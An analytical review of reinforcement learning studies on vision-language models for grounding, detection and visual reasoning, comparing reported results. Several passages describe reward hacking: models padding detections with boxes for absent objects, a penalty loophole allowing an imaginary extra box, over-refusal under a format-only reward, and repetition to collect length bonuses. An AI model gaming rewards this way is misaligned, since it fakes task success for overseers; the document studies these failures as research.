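With the penalty, the COCO score rose to 21.1. The arithmetic below is for the photograph of two dogs and assumes that every correct box is almost perfect.

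| Answer | mAP | Penalty factor | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two correct boxes | 1 | min(1, 2/2) = 1 | 1 |
| Two correct boxes, then six boxes for absent animals and objects | 1 | min(1, 2/8) = 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One correct box | about 0.5 | min(1, 2/1) = 1 | about 0.5 |
| One correct box and one box for a cat that isn't there | about 0.5 | min(1, 2/2) = 1 | about 0.5 |

Returning eight boxes for two dogs now cuts the model's reward by three-quarters. The penalty does not apply to missing boxes, because the minimum keeps the factor at 1 when the model returns too few. Only the mAP part of the reward makes the one-box answer score lower than the two-box answer.

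The last row shows a remaining gap in the penalty, which compares two counts without checking which boxes are wrong. A model that has missed one dog can therefore add an imaginary cat without triggering the penalty. This is inferred from the formula, and Shen and colleagues do not report the model doing it. They do report that training raised precision more than recall at every model size, which they attribute to the penalty making the model more cautious. For the 32B model, precision rose by 16.8 points and recall by 1.1.

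The lab also tried a reward that counts missed objects directly. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs*, a blog article that the lab published in March 2025, describes it as a weighted average of the IoU of matched boxes and a completeness score, 1 − (miss rate + false-alarm rate)/2. If the false-alarm rate is the share of the model's boxes that match nothing, the eight-box answer has a completeness of 0.625 and the one-box answer 0.75. On COCO images with at most ten boxes, the article reports an mAP of 27.5 for this reward and 27.4 for plain average precision, which is no real difference. Adding a reward for keeping correct answers short raised mAP to 29.3.

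*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes another repair: raising the IoU threshold during training so that loosely fitting boxes stop earning reward. This would not have helped here, because the problem was the number of boxes, not how well they fitted.

*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether larger models are less prone to reward hacking, using a different task in which Qwen3-VL models had to decide whether to answer or refuse a question about an image. One of the rewards depended only on the form of the answer and strongly favoured refusing. A much larger model, acting as judge, classed 42.6 per cent of the 2B model's answers as reward hacking and 18.3 per cent of the 32B model's, but it rated more than half of the 32B model's answers as worse than those of the SFT baseline. A better reward, which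 compared the answer with a reference, brought average quality above that baseline at all four model sizes tested. Changing the reward also fixed the problem in VLM-R1.

### Where the detection gains came from

With the penalty in place, the 3B model scored 21.1 on COCO, against 18.5 after SFT and 14.2 before training. Shen and colleagues report its precision as 57.57 in their text and 67.34 in their table. The lower figure also appears in a March 2025 post by Om AI Lab, so the table's figure is probably newer, and it is the better one to use. It puts the model 14 points ahead of SFT, but this may overstate the lead. The untrained model's precision also rose between the post and the table, from 50.9 to 56.1, while the SFT figure stayed at 53.15, perhaps because the lab remeasured everything except the SFT model.

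The training data was the Description Detection Dataset (D³), in which the targets are phrases such as "person wearing a hat on a tennis court". COCO is a fair out-of-domain test in one respect, because the model had to reject most of a list of 80 categories there, after rejecting at most three absent descriptions per image in training.

OVDEval, a harder benchmark, tests different kinds of description separately and uses a version of average precision that guards against redundant boxes. The table compares the 3B model with the specialist detectors Grounding DINO and OmDet.

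| Kind of description | 3B untrained | 3B, SFT | 3B, reinforcement learning | Grounding DINO | OmDet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities | 13.2 | 50.4 | 55.0 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| Logos | 26.5 | 34.9 | 34.6 | 10.3 | 6.1 |
| Landmarks | 21.3 | 50.7 | 47.9 | 15.1 | 26.3 |
| Colour | 2.9 | 4.3 | 4.5 | 9.4 | 22.9 |
| Material | 11.6 | 7.6 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 16.3 |
| Position | 47.9 | 33.7 | 42.9 | 67.5 | 21.2 |
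| Relationships | 13.1 | 13.1 | 21.5 | 10.7 | 42.0 |
| Negation | 38.7 | 34.4 | 37.7 | 52.5 | 35.1 |
| Overall | 25.5 | 26.5 | 31.0 | 25.3 | 25.9 |

Shen and colleagues stress reinforcement learning's lead over SFT on position (9.2 points), relationships (8.4) and negation (3.3), which they see as the tasks that need deeper understanding. Of these three, the model trained with reinforcement learning beat the untrained model only on relationships. On position and negation it did worse than the untrained model, and it leads SFT there because SFT lowered performance even more.

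The overall score for the Qwen models is the average of five groups: names (celebrities, logos and landmarks), attributes (colour and material), position, relationships and negation. Reinforcement learning raised this score by 5.6 points. Names contributed 5.1 points and relationships 1.7, while position lowered the score by 1.0. SFT improved names almost as much. The 3B model must have known most of these faces and buildings already, because training phrases about hats and tennis courts would not have taught it to recognise them. As with Visual-RFT, the training seems mainly to have helped the model use what it knew.

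Names are also the only category where the trained model clearly beats both specialists. On colour it scored 4.5 and OmDet 22.9. Shen and colleagues explain that many of the objects in these tests are small, and that specialists are better at fine local detail. OmDet is also far ahead on relationships, at 42.0 against 21.5. Om AI Lab's post wrongly gives OmDet 11.4 for relationships and 41.98 for colour. The 11.4 is OmDet's average on names, and OmDet's overall score of 25.9 is consistent only with the table's figures. Grounding DINO seems to lead on position and negation, but its figures need some caution because they average 29.7, not the 25.3 that Shen and colleagues list.

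#### Training data and model size

When Shen and colleagues trained on COCO's own categories, the COCO score fell from 14.2 to 12.6 and the OVDEval score from 25.5 to 24.5. Training on D³, which has richer descriptions, raised both, even though the COCO test is closer to the COCO training data. They suggest that single words like "car" give the model nothing to reason about, whereas full phrases do. Om AI Lab's post offers a simpler explanation, that Qwen2.5-VL had already seen so much of COCO that it had nothing left to learn from it. The second explanation fits better with Visual-RFT, where COCO training helped an older and weaker model a lot, but the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

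Reinforcement learning improved all three sizes of model. On COCO, the 3B model's score rose from 14.2 to 21.1, the 7B's from 14.4 to 21.9 and the 32B's from 18.6 to 23.0. On OVDEval, the gains were 5.6, 3.3 and 4.0 points, but the 32B model scored 32.8 before reinforcement learning, higher than either smaller model scored after it. Scores on negation rose by 4 to 5 points in the two larger models and fell by 1 in the smallest. Shen and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning brings out abilities a model already has and adds few new ones.

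#### The "aha moment"

With the length penalty, the model began to write down which objects were present before drawing any boxes. In Om AI Lab's example, the prompt lists eight descriptions for a picture of a tennis court, including a white swan and a volleyball on the beach. The model writes that only the tennis-related objects are present, then boxes three of them. The lab calls this an "OD aha moment" (OD is object detection) and says nobody trained or prompted the model to do it.

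However, the prompt did ask for written reasoning, and the penalty favours identifying the absent objects first. *Trials, Errors, and Breakthroughs* shows that after the lab added its reward for short correct answers, one model's entire reasoning about some plastic chairs was "4", and another wrote only "image." before finding an iron door. Both sample answers look orderly. It is hard to see the tennis example as evidence of a general ability to reason when a small change in the reward can shrink the reasoning to a single word or number.

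### Does SFT memorise and reinforcement learning generalise?

Shen and colleagues say their findings strongly support the conclusion of *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, January 2025). Chu, Zhai and colleagues trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama vision-language model on two tasks and then changed the rules or the pictures.

The first task was a card game in which the model sees four cards and has to combine their values into an equation that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. When the cards came as images, the model solved 11.2 per cent of the games under the new rule before this training, 14.2 per cent after reinforcement learning and 5.6 per cent after SFT. The second task was finding the way through real streets. The model gave directions as compass points in training and as left and right in the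 test. Its accuracy on single steps rose from 35.7 to 45.0 per cent with reinforcement learning and fell to 2.5 per cent with SFT. The result was similar when the pictures changed. After reinforcement learning on routes in New York, the model completed 77.8 per cent of routes in other cities, up from 16.7 per cent, while SFT lowered the figure to 11.1 per cent.

These are big differences, but the experiments are not much like VLM-R1. Chu and colleagues used PPO, and a checking program told the model what was wrong with its answer and let it try again. In the text version of the card game, reinforcement learning improved performance under the new rule by 6.0 points with ten attempts, but by only 0.5 with one. VLM-R1 gives the model one attempt and no feedback. Chu and colleagues also needed SFT to get started. Without it, the model's output was too rambling for the program to read its answers,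 and every reinforcement learning run on the card game failed. Too much SFT, however, did damage that reinforcement learning could not repair.

VLM-R1 gives some support to the claim that reinforcement learning generalises. The LISA result points that way, as does the smaller gap that Lu and colleagues found, and training on D³ carried over to COCO. The claim that SFT memorises has much less support. Chu and colleagues define memorising as producing near-exact copies of training examples. A model that memorised RefCOCO should get better at RefCOCO, but the SFT model did not improve. Its 1.7-point drop on LISA is small and may be partly noise. On detection, SFT generalised quite well, adding 4.3 points on COCO compared with 6.9 for reinforcement learning.

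Some of the lab's own results also go against the slogan. In one early comparison, it trained the 3B model on COCO with plain mAP as the reward and tested it on RefGTA's video game scenes. The untrained model scored 71.8, the SFT model 70.4 and the reinforced model 67.4. SFT was also nearly ten points ahead on RefCOCO. This reward was the faulty one, so the comparison is hardly a fair test of the method, but it does show that reinforcement learning doesn't generalise by itself. The reward and the data have to suit the task, and for detection the lab needed several attempts to find a combination that worked. Perception-R1, a later project, found visual tasks on which SFT did better. Shen and colleagues conclude that complex tasks need their own optimisation, and they leave transfer between tasks to future work. Vero later took up that problem with one training recipe for many kinds of visual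 task.

Grounding across several images gives a further reason to doubt the slogan. Bai, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniVG-R1*, trained Qwen2-VL on questions such as which piece of furniture in one picture could deal with the objects in another. Using the same 21,000 examples, reinforcement learning alone scored 57.4 on the multi-image benchmark MIG-Bench, and SFT on written-out reasoning scored 64.5. Bai and colleagues think the untrained model, at 30.2, was too weak at these questions to find good reasoning by trial and error, so they began with a cold start on 90,000 examples, most of them with reasoning written by a larger model. This brought the score to 69.0, and GRPO with an IoU reward on 10,000 more examples raised it to 70.7. Easy questions, which GRPO weights as heavily as hard ones, soon dominated the training. Giving the hard ones more weight raised the score to 72.6, against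 63.5 for the best earlier system. On LISA, which was not in the training data, the model scored 59.7, up from 49.2. Lu and colleagues attribute reinforcement learning's advantage to its neglect of hard questions, but Bai and colleagues got better results by giving those questions more weight.

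## Perception-R1: matching many boxes at once, and whether written reasoning helps

When a picture contains several objects, computing the reward requires deciding which predicted box to compare with which true one. *Perception-R1* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, released in April 2025 and presented at NeurIPS that year) uses a method from conventional object detectors, which pair boxes with objects in whatever way gives the best total score. (Xiao and colleagues use the same name for a different method.) Yu, Lin and colleagues also reported that written reasoning made their models worse at all four tasks they tried. Other groups have since tested this on other tasks and larger models.

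The four tasks were grounding a phrase with one box, transcribing a page of text (OCR), counting objects and detecting objects. For OCR, the reward depends on how many edits would turn the model's text into the correct text. For counting, the model marks each object with a point and then counts the points. The reward depends on how far each point lies from a true one. Yu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, using the 2B version of Qwen2-VL for the first three and the 3B version of Qwen2.5-VL for detection.

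### Pairing boxes with objects

Suppose the model returns N boxes y₁ to y_N, and Φ(y, z) is the IoU between a predicted box y and a true box z. The rule searches for the assignment σ, with no true box used twice, that maximises the total

Φ(y₁, z_σ(1)) + … + Φ(y_N, z_σ(N))

and the reward is this maximum divided by N. Mathematicians call this bipartite matching, because it links the members of two separate sets.

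Suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the dataset lists the left dog first. The model boxes the right dog first, with an IoU of 0.9, and then the left dog, with an IoU of 0.8. A rule that pairs boxes in the order they are listed compares each box with the wrong dog, so both IoUs and the reward are 0. Matching each box to the correct dog gives a reward of (0.9 + 0.8)/2 = 0.85. Without matching, GRPO would discourage an accurate answer because the model listed the dogs in a different order from the dataset.

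Matching also helps when objects overlap. Suppose the two dogs stand close together and the IoUs are as follows.

| | Dog 1 | Dog 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Box A | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Box B | 0.50 | 0.04 |

If the rule takes the best single pair first, it matches box A with dog 1 and box B with dog 2, for an average of 0.32. The best overall assignment matches A with dog 2 and B with dog 1, for an average of 0.50. Yu and colleagues find it with the Hungarian algorithm, a method from the 1950s that avoids trying every possible assignment. With ten boxes and ten objects, there are more than 3.6 million.

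Dividing by N has the same weakness as the Visual-RFT reward, since a model that boxes one dog well and ignores the other loses no reward. For detection, Yu and colleagues therefore add a reward for the right category, a reward for finding the right number of objects, based on the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and a penalty for missed objects. They tested the parts by adding them one at a time on a sample of 10,000 COCO images. IoU alone raised mAP from the untrained model's 16.1 to 18.8. Adding the category reward raised it to 20.2, the F1 reward to 27.6 and the penalty to 28.1. The F1 reward accounted for more than half of the total gain.

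With all 110,000 COCO training images, the score reached 31.9. In Yu and colleagues' own comparison, this beats only YOLOv3 (27.9) and is below Faster R-CNN (35.6) and DETR (42.0), although they say that it matches or exceeds specialist detectors.

In VLM-R1, training on COCO lowered the same 3B model's COCO score. Yu and colleagues nearly doubled that score with COCO images, so Om AI Lab can't be right that the model had nothing more to learn from COCO. The prompt is one likely reason for the difference. Yu and colleagues' training prompts listed all the COCO categories, as the final test does, while Shen and colleagues' included only a few that were absent from the image. The rewards and the amount of data also differed, so the prompt may not be the whole explanation.

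### What the ablations found

The table gives the main comparisons, measured by accuracy at an IoU of 0.5 for the three RefCOCO sets, F1 for OCR, accuracy for counting and mAP for detection.

| Task | Untrained | SFT | Reinforcement learning (RL) | SFT, then RL | RL with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefCOCO | 86.8 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 88.4 | 75.1 |
| RefCOCO+ | 77.1 | 80.7 | 81.7 | 80.7 | 67.9 |
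| RefCOCOg | 83.3 | 84.6 | 85.7 | 85.1 | 71.3 |
| OCR | 94.4 | 95.3 | 95.7 | 97.3 | 77.3 |
| Counting, validation set | 60.2 | 58.0 | 78.1 | 77.1 | 74.9 |
| Counting, test set | 50.5 | 59.9 | 75.6 | 75.4 | 72.8 |
| Detection | 16.1 | 25.9 | 31.9 | 30.8 | 25.7 |

Replacing bipartite matching with matching boxes in the order the model output them lowered the detection score from 31.9 to 23.5. Yu and colleagues say that counting also suffered substantially, but it fell only from 78.1 to 77.1 on one set and from 75.6 to 75.4 on the other. They report the same 77.1 and 75.4 for SFT followed by reinforcement learning, so one pair may be a copying error.

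Written reasoning lowered the score on every task, but by very different amounts. On counting and detection, the reasoning model still did far better than the untrained one. On grounding and OCR it did much worse than the untrained one, by 11.7 points on RefCOCO and 17.1 on OCR. For detection, the fair comparison is 25.7 with reasoning against 28.1 without. The 28.1 equals Yu and colleagues' result on the 10,000-image sample, so they probably ran this test on that sample.

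#### Is perceptual perplexity an explanation?

Yu and colleagues write that reinforcement learning alone did worse on grounding and OCR than either SFT or SFT followed by reinforcement learning, but better on counting and detection. They attribute the difference to "perceptual perplexity", which they say is high when a task involves many objects and categories.

The paper's own figures don't support the first half of this claim. Reinforcement learning alone beat SFT alone on all three grounding sets and on OCR, though by only 0.4 to 1.1 points. Combining the two did better only on OCR, at 97.3 against 95.7, and even that is doubtful because another row of the same table gives 98.4 for the full system. The figures do support a small lead for reinforcement learning over SFT on two tasks and a large one on the other two.

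In language modelling, perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. Yu and colleagues neither define nor measure a visual version, so the term mostly relabels the tasks on which reinforcement learning had a large advantage. They could have measured the untrained model's uncertainty on each task and checked whether it predicted that advantage.

There are at least two simpler explanations. The first is room for improvement. A model that starts at 94.4 on OCR can gain at most 5.6 points, while one that starts at 16.1 on detection can gain far more. LISA-Grounding partly tests this explanation because it is hard but requires only one box. In VLM-R1, reinforcement learning's lead over SFT was much larger on LISA-Grounding than on RefCOCO, which suggests that difficulty matters even with one object. But Lu and colleagues found only a small lead on LISA, so this evidence is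 weak.

The second explanation is the order of the boxes. SFT trains the model to reproduce one particular list, so it penalises a correct box that appears elsewhere in the list. Reinforcement learning with matching accepts the boxes in any order. On detection, reinforcement learning without matching scored 23.5, below SFT's 25.9, so matching may account for reinforcement learning's whole lead there. It can't account for the lead on counting, where reinforcement learning stayed more than 15 points ahead of SFT even without matching.

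#### The clash with VLM-R1

VLM-R1 also wrote out its reasoning, yet it improved on all three RefCOCO sets. Both projects found that reinforcement learning beats SFT on RefCOCO by a small margin, but their results with written reasoning differ. When writing out its reasoning, VLM-R1 gained 1.9 points over its starting point, while Perception-R1 lost 11.7.

The training data is unlikely to explain this, because both groups drew it from the RefCOCO family, although Yu and colleagues used only 5,000 examples. The starting model is a more likely explanation, since Qwen2-VL-2B is older and smaller than the Qwen2.5-VL-3B that Shen and colleagues used, and may write poorer reasoning. Reasoning seems to lower a stronger model's score very little. In the *Dr. Seg* experiments, the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL scored 88.8 on RefCOCO before training, and VisionReasoner, a system built on it that reasons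 before answering, scored 88.6.

The baselines differ too. Shen and colleagues compared their reasoning model only with an untrained model and an SFT model, so their results don't rule out that reinforcement learning with direct answers would have done better. Their largest gain was on the indirect questions in LISA-Grounding, while Yu and colleagues tested grounding only on RefCOCO phrases.

### Does written reasoning help perception?

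Chen and colleagues concluded in the same month that the reasoning is essential, because their aircraft model did much worse when the test prompt asked for a direct answer. But they had trained that model only with reasoning, so the drop may just reflect an unfamiliar format. Before this training, the same 7B model did better without reasoning, scoring 55.5 per cent compared with 47.6 on aircraft, and 56.9 compared with 49.8 on spatial questions.

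They also tried paying the model to write more. An earlier project had added a fixed bonus per token, and its model collected the bonus by repeating itself. Chen and colleagues used a bonus that levels off instead:

R = 1 / (1 + e^−(L − 100))

where L is the length of the response. At 95 tokens this is about 0.01 and at 105 about 0.99, so in practice it is a one-point bonus for writing more than 100 tokens. Longer answers went with better results on spatial questions and worse results on aircraft, where the model mainly has to recognise what it sees.

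#### Training without reasoning

A cleaner test is to train one model to reason and another to answer directly. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) did this with Qwen2-VL in *To Think or Not To Think*. Their direct-answer version uses the prompt "Please directly output the answer" and drops the format reward. It gives a reward of 1 only if the whole output equals the correct answer, so any output that includes reasoning gets 0. They got the idea from image classification, where a model trained to reason suddenly began writing much shorter responses at certain steps, just as its accuracy jumped.

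The table gives their results in per cent. CVBench contains spatial questions, such as which object is nearer, and AlgoPuzzleVQA is an out-of-domain test for models trained on the other puzzles.

| Test | 2B, reasoning | 2B, direct | 7B, reasoning | 7B, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVBench | 70.4 | 76.8 | 80.4 | 80.7 |
| PuzzleVQA | 52.5 | 70.9 | 66.6 | 80.7 |
| AlgoPuzzleVQA | 27.7 | 29.2 | 24.8 | 29.4 |
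| MathVista (mathematics) | 44.9 | 48.8 | 64.6 | 59.1 |
| MathVision (mathematics) | 16.5 | 13.5 | 21.7 | 18.1 |

Direct answers scored higher than written reasoning on spatial questions and puzzles, but reasoning scored higher on mathematics with the larger model. Li and colleagues report that direct answers also matched or beat reasoning on grounding and detection. On CVBench, reasoning scored 6.4 points below direct answers with the smaller model and 0.3 points below with the larger one, so Perception-R1's large losses from reasoning may have come partly from its small model. Training the 2B model on the spatial data took 139 minutes with direct answers and 599 minutes with reasoning.

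Li and colleagues ran two more tests to find out why reasoning hurts. In the first, the model answered before explaining, so the explanation could not affect the answer. The 2B model scored 73.7 on CVBench, between the other two versions, which suggests that writing the reasoning first makes the answer harder to learn. In the second, they gave a model trained to reason an empty reasoning block at test time. It improved on spatial questions and puzzles but stayed well behind the model trained on direct answers. So reasoning hurts partly during training and partly when the model answers.

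The reasoning and the final answer also sometimes disagreed. When they did, the final answer was right much more often, so the model was apparently not relying on its written reasoning.

Li and colleagues then let the model choose whether to reason. It settled on always reasoning or never reasoning, rather than choosing question by question. On mathematics, the 2B model stopped reasoning and the 7B model continued, which was the better policy for each. *Think or Not?* (2025) shows why choosing per question could help. On AITZ, a set of phone-navigation tasks, 52.1 per cent of a 3B model's answers were right both with and without reasoning, and another 14.5 per cent were right only without it. Prompting the model to skip reasoning on easy questions didn't work, so the project teaches skipping in an SFT stage before reinforcement learning. Some later work leaves reasoning out. *Taxonomy-Aware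 Representation Alignment for Hierarchical Visual Recognition with Large Multimodal Models* (He, Tan and Peng, 2026) uses direct answers by default for naming plants and animals, citing Li and colleagues' result.

#### Chest X-rays and the Qwen3-VL scores

One objection to these experiments is that the models were small and nobody had first taught them to reason about images. Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues (2025) partly addressed this in *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the 8B version of Qwen3-VL on over a million chest X-ray examples, then gave one copy a cold start that included about 28,000 written reasoning examples. They then trained both copies with GRPO, using the same reward for grounding. Like Perception-R1's reward, it pairs boxes with the Hungarian algorithm, but it then computes an F1 score in which each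 pair counts in proportion to its IoU, so missed objects and extra boxes both lower the score.

They also ran GRPO on the general-purpose Qwen3-VL, in its direct-answer ("Instruct") and reasoning ("Thinking") versions, without the X-ray training. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5 after reinforcement learning.

| Task | General model, direct | General model, reasoning | X-ray model, direct | X-ray model, reasoning |
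|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 79.0 | 68.8 | 84.5 | 84.9 |
| Abnormalities | 36.0 | 27.6 | 45.9 | 43.9 |
| Phrases, MS-CXR | 79.4 | 76.1 | 87.9 | 86.4 |
| Phrases, PadChest-GR | 55.3 | 42.0 | 63.0 | 60.5 |

Reasoning gave the better score in only one of the eight comparisons, by 0.4 points. In the X-ray model, the losses are small enough that reasoning is better described as useless than as harmful. Gundersen and colleagues suggest that the cold start may have damaged the model, that the reasoning may have contained nothing helpful, or that the model may have needed to look at the image again while reasoning. The cold-start examples may also matter, because a larger model wrote them after seeing the correct boxes, so its text may justify an answer without showing how to find one.

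The published scores of the largest Qwen3-VL models, which have 235 billion parameters, also suggest that reasoning can hurt grounding. Gundersen and colleagues averaged the scores by type of task. On 2D and 3D grounding, the Instruct version averaged 57.1 and the Thinking version 54.8, and Instruct scored higher on four of the six benchmarks. On science, mathematics and puzzles, Thinking scored higher on 13 of 14. The averages mix benchmarks with different scales, and the two versions may differ in more than whether they reason, but the scores make it unlikely that reasoning hurts grounding only in small models.

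Evidence is fairly consistent that reasoning either doesn't help or hurts performance on tasks where the model has to find something the prompt names. There is less evidence for indirect questions. Visual-RFT gained slightly from reasoning on LISA, but none of these studies closely compared the two kinds of training on such questions.

### Dr. Seg: searching broadly

Sun and colleagues kept the reasoning but tried to make it broader. They argue that in mathematics each step limits what can follow, so training should make the model's search narrower and deeper. In perception, a model can find the right object in many ways, such as by its colour, shape, material or position relative to other things, so they think training should encourage breadth. Yu and colleagues hold nearly the opposite view, that perception consists mostly of single-step predictions that leave little to explore. The two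 groups disagree partly because they study different tasks. Sun and colleagues work mainly on reasoning segmentation, where the model must outline the object that answers an indirect question, such as which part of a house gives a view of the outside.

Their direct evidence for breadth is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is about each token it writes. Entropy fell smoothly during training in published results on mathematics, but kept fluctuating in their segmentation runs. This is suggestive at most, because the mathematics runs used different models and data, and entropy can fluctuate for reasons unrelated to exploration.

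#### Two changes to GRPO

The first change, Look-to-Confirm, modifies the prompt and the format reward. The model must put the parts of its reasoning that attend to visual details inside "look" tags, and it earns a point for including the tags.

The second change, the Distribution-Ranked Reward, is meant to stop a part of the reward with a wide spread from dominating the others. It measures the IoU of the boxes, the agreement between the number of predicted and true objects, and the distance between predicted and true points. It replaces each measurement with the share of the last 2,048 answers that it equals or beats, then averages the three shares. If the shares are 40 per cent for IoU, 100 per cent for count and 55 per cent for points, the reward is (0.40 + 1.00 + 0.55)/3 = 0.65.

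Ranking puts the three parts on one scale, but it can penalise small errors heavily. Suppose 80 per cent of recent answers have the right number of objects. An answer that finds four objects out of five scores 0.8 for count before ranking, but at most 0.2 afterwards, because it can match or beat only the other 20 per cent. This follows from the formula, but Sun and colleagues don't discuss it.

#### Results

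The baseline is VisionReasoner, another group's system, retrained under the same conditions. All the models pass boxes and points to SAM 2. The scores are the average percentage overlap of the resulting outlines. ReasonSeg is the out-of-domain test with indirect questions.

| 7B model | RefCOCO | RefCOCO+ | RefCOCOg | ReasonSeg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-VL | 79.9 | 76.8 | 72.8 | 56.9 |
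| Baseline | 79.0 | 75.3 | 72.5 | 65.5 |
| Look tags only | 79.0 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 66.1 |
| Ranked reward only | 80.1 | 76.6 | 73.9 | 65.5 |
| Both | 80.2 | 76.8 | 74.2 | 67.8 |

On the three RefCOCO sets, the full method scored at most 1.4 points above the untrained model, and the baseline scored slightly below it. This again suggests that reinforcement learning with reasoning helps little with plain descriptions. On indirect questions, the baseline gained 8.6 points, and the two changes together added another 2.3. They also raised the COCO detection score from 37.7 to 40.1 and accuracy on CountBench, a counting test, from 87.6 to 91.5.

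Sun and colleagues tested whether the tags helped only because they made the model write more. Prompting the trained baseline to reason at greater length lowered its ReasonSeg score to 63.1, and prompting it to use look tags lowered it to 59.6. When they retrained the model with other words in the tags, it scored 64.9 with unrelated words and 65.6 with "wait", compared with 67.8 with "look". The wording seems to matter, but this doesn't show that the model examined the image more widely, since it could have learned to write descriptions that only sound observant.

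The gains also depend on how many past answers each new answer is compared with. Using the last 128 instead of 2,048 cut the ReasonSeg score to 63.3, below the baseline, and using 8,192 gave 65.2. Much of the 2.3-point gain could therefore have come from choosing this number on the same questions used to measure the gain. The full method also did better on ReasonSeg's separate test questions, which is some reassurance. It scored 65.6, against 61.5 for the retrained baseline and 63.6 for VisionReasoner's published result.

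Every trained model in these comparisons writes its reasoning before it answers, so the comparisons can show that one style of reasoning beats another on indirect questions, but not that reasoning beats a direct answer. Testing that would require training the same 7B model on the same 7,000 examples to return boxes and points immediately, then evaluating it on ReasonSeg.

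## R1-Onevision and Vision-R1: describing images in text for a text-only reasoner

Written reasoning did little for models that draw boxes, but in Li and colleagues' experiments it helped the larger model with mathematics. That makes sense, since a problem about a diagram or chart often takes several more steps after the model has read the picture. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to reason at length about text through reinforcement learning alone, and in early 2025 several groups tried the same with images. Others used reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, which cannot read images. *R1-Onevision* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2025) and *Vision-R1* (Huang, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used other models to describe each image, gave DeepSeek-R1 the description to reason about, and then trained a vision-language model to imitate the reasoning. The vision-language model gets the original images, not the descriptions,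 both in training and afterwards.

### Reinforcement learning without a cold start

*R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported that reinforcement learning alone was enough. Like DeepSeek-R1-Zero, its VisualThinker-R1-Zero started from a model without instruction training, the 2B version of Qwen2-VL. The model was trained with GRPO on questions about position, depth and number from SAT, a dataset of simulated scenes. The prompt ended with "Let me solve this step by step" and an opening tag for the reasoning. Training used the usual accuracy and format rewards and ran for 1,500 steps, with eight responses of up to 700 tokens to each question.

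At first the responses became shorter, because the untrained model tended to write HTML code and soon stopped doing so. Then they grew longer, and as they did, accuracy on CVBench rose. The model also began to reconsider its answers. After concluding that a bed was not above a doorway, it wrote "But wait! I can think of something else." DeepSeek had called this behaviour an "aha moment". Zhou and colleagues treat it and the growing length as the mark of a true replication.

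VisualThinker-R1-Zero scored 59.5 on CVBench, up from 31.4 before training, while SFT on the same data reached 57.8. Much of this 28-point rise probably has little to do with reasoning. Before training, the model scored 0.2 per cent on the depth questions, which ask which of two objects is nearer, although guessing would score about 50. It scored 0 on VSR, a test of true-or-false statements about spatial relations. Scores so far below chance suggest that the scorer could not parse its answers. The instruction-trained version of the same model scored 55.6 with no further training, about four points below VisualThinker-R1-Zero.

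Zhou and colleagues also applied reinforcement learning to that instruction-trained version, and it reached 66.0, but its reasoning became trivial. Asked whether a box or a desk was closer to the camera, it wrote that it would measure the distance to each and then answered "box". A bonus of 0.001 points per token only made it repeat itself. It still scored higher than the model that showed the signs of reasoning. In a second table, Zhou and colleagues report 63.6 for what seems to be the same instruction-trained setup, so results may vary between runs by more than the 1.6 points that separate reinforcement learning from SFT on the untrained model.

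*Advancing Multimodal Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning with Cold Start* (2025) gives another reason not to rely on these signs. It counted phrases such as "re-evaluate" and "re-check" in answers to MathVision, a set of competition problems with pictures. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-VL-7B already used them in 6.1 per cent of its answers. MM-Eureka, a version trained with GRPO, used them in 12.0 per cent, but those answers were slightly less accurate, at 18.7 per cent against 20.2.

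Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with reinforcement learning alone on about 10,000 mathematics problems, with equal rewards for format and accuracy and 16 answers to each problem. They called the result Vision-R1-Zero. Its answers averaged 1,285 tokens, and its average score on three visual mathematics benchmarks rose only from 49.6 to 50.7. They concluded that it is hard to produce complex reasoning with reinforcement learning alone, at least with limited data and computing power.

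The average combines gains of 2.5 points on MathVista and 5.9 on MathVerse with a loss of 5.3 on MM-Math. On MathVerse, the score ended slightly higher than that of the finished Vision-R1. Reinforcement learning alone improved the scores of both VisualThinker-R1-Zero and Vision-R1-Zero, so the main disagreement between the two projects is about whether the models learned to reason at length. Zhou and colleagues suspect that instruction training hinders this, and Huang and colleagues' model did have such training. But instruction training doesn't seem to hurt accuracy. In *SFT or RL?*, Chen, Tu and colleagues (2025) ran GRPO on both versions of the 7B Qwen2-VL. The instruction-trained version averaged 32.5 on six mathematics benchmarks, and the other averaged 30.7.

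### Turning images into text

Yang and colleagues wanted descriptions in formal languages, whose strict grammar leaves less room for ambiguity than ordinary captions do. They chose the language to suit the kind of image. They used GPT-4o for most of the work, Grounding DINO for bounding boxes and EasyOCR for reading text.

| Kind of image | Description | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit diagram | SPICE, a language for simulating circuits | GPT-4o |
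| Flowchart | Mermaid or PlantUML, languages for drawing diagrams | GPT-4o |
| Table | CSV or JSON data | GPT-4o |
| Screen layout | HTML | GPT-4o |
| Chart | Code for the plotting library Matplotlib | GPT-4o |
| Everyday scene | Caption, with boxes for the main objects | GPT-4o, Grounding DINO |
| Printed or handwritten text | Text with positions, rebuilt as a document | EasyOCR, GPT-4o |
| Picture containing text | Caption, boxes and text | All three |
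| Mathematical figure | Suggested strategies for the reasoning | GPT-4o |

For example, a circuit with a 9-volt battery and a 100-ohm resistor becomes two lines of SPICE, "V1 1 0 9" and "R1 1 0 100". Each line gives a component's name, the two points it connects and its value. A text model can calculate from these lines that the current is 0.09 amperes. The lines don't show whether the battery is on the left or the right of the drawing, because SPICE doesn't record layout.

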